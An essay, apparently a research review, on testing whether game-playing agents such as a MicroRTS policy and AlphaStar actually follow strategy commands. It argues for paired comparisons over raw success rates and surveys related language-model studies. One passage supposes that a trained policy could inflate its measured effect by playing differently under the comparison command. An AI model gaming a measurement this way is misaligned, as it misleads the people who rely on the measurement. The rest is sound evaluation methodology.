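Leenders and colleagues give three reasons. The first is that a success rate depends on where the command is issued. OFFENSE becomes available only once an army exists, so training mostly measured it in positions where the army could easily meet the criterion. The policy succeeded in all eight windows in the check with six units, but in none of eight in the paired games against coacAI, which began shortly after the opening.

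The policy also meets some criteria by default. DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY describe what it does anyway when it plays for the game reward. HARASS requires only one worker to stay in the enemy's half, and the policy met this criterion in 15 of 22 paired games (68%), although the command sent no more workers forward. HEAVY determined the whole army, but the policy met its criterion in only 14 of 20 games (70%) because some games ended before it had produced enough units. The two success rates are therefore almost the same, even though HARASS had no effect and HEAVY had a large one.

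The third reason involves the "strategist", a separate program that chose commands during part of training according to how often they had led to wins. It rarely chose a command that had no effect, because such a command won no more often than the default. In the last tenth of training, OFFENSE appeared in 3% of plans against coacAI, which left few results for updating its multiplier. This reason is probably the least important of the three, because 40% of training games still took their commands from randomly generated schedules.

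In each case, nothing pushed the multiplier up much. At a success rate of 0.79, it increases by 0.0001 per update, so a rise of 0.1 would take 1,000 updates. HARASS finished with a multiplier of 0.06, almost the minimum.

Their remedy is to keep the objective and change the measurement, by estimating each success rate from paired games that compare the command with another command in the same state. The training signal would then be closer to:

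effect = P(success | this command, state) − P(success | another command, same state)

For a command like HARASS, this should be near zero, and its multiplier would rise.

The researchers haven't trained a policy with this remedy, which would probably change more than the measurement. If the policy meets a criterion 70% of the time under every command, the effect can't exceed 0.3 unless that rate falls under the other command, so a target of 0.8 would no longer make sense. The policy could also increase the effect by playing differently under the other command while playing the same way under HARASS. Each measurement also needs a second game from the same position, which takes computing time and requires a game whose state the researchers can copy.

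### Stronger play from training with commands

Leenders and colleagues also trained a policy without commands, using the same basic architecture, number of steps and opponents. Each version then played 100 games against each of 12 bots. The table shows win rates, excluding draws, against the four strongest bots. For the last column, the researchers used separate games to pick one combination of commands for each opponent, and the policy kept that combination for the whole game.

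| Opponent | In training? | Without commands | Commands chosen during play | Fixed commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | No | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TMA | Yes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| agent_sota | Yes | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| obiBotKenobi | No | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The gains against RAISocketAI, agent_sota and obiBotKenobi are far too large to be sampling error. The small loss against TMA is not significant, and neither is any difference against the eight weaker bots. In 100 games between the two policies, the one with commands won 97.

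Choosing commands during play did not produce this gain, because fixed commands did about as well against every opponent. The strategist never changed the posture command in these games and mostly varied the economy. Knowing the opponent in advance also helped little. Picking the best of 18 fixed combinations for each opponent averaged 0.954, compared with 0.921 for always using GROW and LIGHT, and this advantage disappeared when the researchers picked the combinations on half the games and scored them on the other half.

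The stronger play must therefore come from how the policy trained. The policy without commands made fewer than two military units per game against RAISocketAI and TMA. It beat TMA by attacking with workers, which destroyed the barracks and then the base in 99 of 100 games, but it lost 98 of 100 games against RAISocketAI with the same attack. Composition commands kept the policy trained with them practising with armies, which probably prevented it from settling on the worker attack. DeepMind gave AlphaStar z for a similar reason.

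The policy without commands also lacked the part of the network that chooses military units and the training loss that went with it, so some of the gain could have come from those.

A larger uncertainty is that Leenders and colleagues trained each version only once, so a lucky or unlucky run could account for part of the difference. They also trained on three maps of 16 × 16 squares but ran these evaluations on only one of them, always from the same starting side. MicroRTS has three types of military unit, and these tests had no fog of war, so the strength results may not carry over to StarCraft II. The finding that a command can have a high success rate without having any effect depends much less on the game, because one clear example is enough to establish it.

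### Earlier and recent tests in other games

*Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Wang and Wu, 2022) reasoned that an obedient policy should lose when given bad commands. The researchers used MiniRTS, another simplified strategy game, and 63,285 written commands from games in which one person gave orders and another carried them out. Their method alternated between reinforcement learning without commands and imitation of the human games. The resulting policy won 57.8% of its games without commands and 0.9% when a program told it to build the worst possible units. A policy trained by reinforcement learning without further imitation still won 15.9% under the same bad commands. A policy given random commands during reinforcement learning learned to ignore commands, presumably because following them usually made it play worse.

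The researchers also tested the policies directly by asking each to build a particular unit at the start of a game, but the results were less clear. The policy they classed as ignoring commands still built the requested unit 82% to 99% of the time. They attribute this to its early imitation training and to how easy the task is. Another policy in the same class succeeded 70% to 83% of the time for three types of unit and about 2% for the other three. It may have built the first three types in most games, whatever the command was. Comparing each result with how often the policy built that unit without a request would have settled this.

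Language models can take strategy requests in ordinary words, but most tests of whether they follow those requests haven't compared the result with what the system would have done without them. In *Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 12 StarCraft II players talked to a language model that adjusted a scripted bot during the match. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well it followed instructions, the system averaged 4.1 for novices, 4.4 for intermediate players and 2.8 for experts. The paper attributes these scores to the research team in one place and to the players in another. Either way, a bot that was already going to build Roaches gets the top score when a player asks for Roaches. Scores may have been lower for experts because they asked for more unusual things, but with only four players in each group, the difference could have other causes.

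Other StarCraft II tests of language models measure winning. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark covering many video games, uses a model's win rate against StarCraft II's built-in opponents. Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, describe "strategic drift", in which a model's individual decisions stop adding up to a consistent plan. Giving the same model a memory of past wins raised its win rate against a mid-level built-in opponent from 60% to 75%. This fits their explanation, but a higher win rate doesn't show that the model kept to its plan. They used models up to GPT-4o, and newer ones may drift less.

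Poker allows a more exact test, because a program can calculate which action a rule requires. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a simple rule based on its chance of winning the hand and the price of staying in. A separate program calculated the action the rule required, and the model chose that action in 62.1% of decisions. Wang then ran two versions of the prompt at the same table, one of which told the model to apply the rule mechanically. The model followed the rule 68.8% of the time with this instruction and 60.6% without it, so changing only the wording changed play by about eight percentage points, though the two versions didn't face identical hands.

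In 218 decisions, the model stated the rule correctly, estimated its chances reasonably well and still chose an action that the rule prohibited. In 217 of them, it played more cautiously than the rule required. An average would hide this pattern, which suggests that the model would follow instructions to play cautiously more reliably than instructions to play aggressively.

*CrafterDojo* (2025) comes closer to the comparison that Leenders and colleagues recommend. It compares an agent that follows written instructions with one that receives none, to check that the instructions, rather than the agent's habits, drive behaviour. But the two agents were trained separately, so differences in training can also affect the result, and they play a survival game instead of a strategy game.

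### Was AlphaStar steerable only by retraining?

Leenders and colleagues write that systems such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are "steered only by retraining" and that their strategy exists only implicitly in the network's weights. This is a fair description of AlphaStar on the public server, where it played without a z and nobody outside DeepMind could request an opening.

But the claim doesn't account for z, which Leenders and colleagues don't mention. Anyone with the trained network could supply a different z without changing the weights, although it is unknown how much this would have changed the agent's play. StarCraft Commander's partial response to z suggests that AlphaStar's main agents would have responded at least somewhat. The claim about retraining is therefore unproven for the main agents and may be wrong.

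### The same test for AlphaStar

A paired test could settle whether commands change behaviour for any saved main agent. The first part wouldn't require new matches. Testers would take a recorded match at 0:40, when a Protoss player can still choose between a cannon rush and early aircraft. They would run everything the agent had observed through its network twice, once with a cannon-rush z and once with an aircraft z, and compare the probabilities of placing a Forge and a Gateway. This would measure responsiveness directly, without noise from random actions.

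Testers would have to run the network from the start of the match each time they changed z, because the policy's memory reflects z. If they changed z at 0:40 but kept the old memory, the earlier z could still influence the choice. Changing z mid-match would also be unlike AlphaStar's training, in which one z applied to a whole match. The MicroRTS policy, by contrast, had trained with commands that changed during play.

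In the second part, both copies would play on from 0:40 against the same frozen opponent with the same random seed. The testers would measure things anyone can check in the game, such as the time of the first Stargate and the number of Photon Cannons within range of the enemy base at 2:30. The edit distance used in training is a poor substitute for these measurements, as ROA-Star's exploiters showed.

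An invented example shows why the comparison matters.

| Request | Agent plays it when requested | Agent plays it under the other request | Effect of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early aircraft | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Cannon rush | 60% | 2% | 58 points |

The aircraft request would rank first on adherence alone, but the agent opens with aircraft almost regardless of z, just as the MicroRTS policy kept a worker in the enemy's half without needing HARASS. Only the cannon-rush request gives a user much control. With 100 matches for each request, the standard error of each effect would be at most about 7 percentage points, so chance could explain the effect of the aircraft request but not that of the cannon-rush request.

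Testers should also request strategies that are likely to lose. The result for HEAVY is convincing partly because the policy followed the command even though it lost eight games in a row. For AlphaStar, testers could request a cannon rush against an exploiter that reliably stops cannon rushes. If the agent rushed against ordinary opponents but not against this one, z would control it only when following the request did little to reduce its chance of winning.

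DeepMind could run this test if it kept the trained agents. Outsiders could try it on DI-star, whose models anyone can download.
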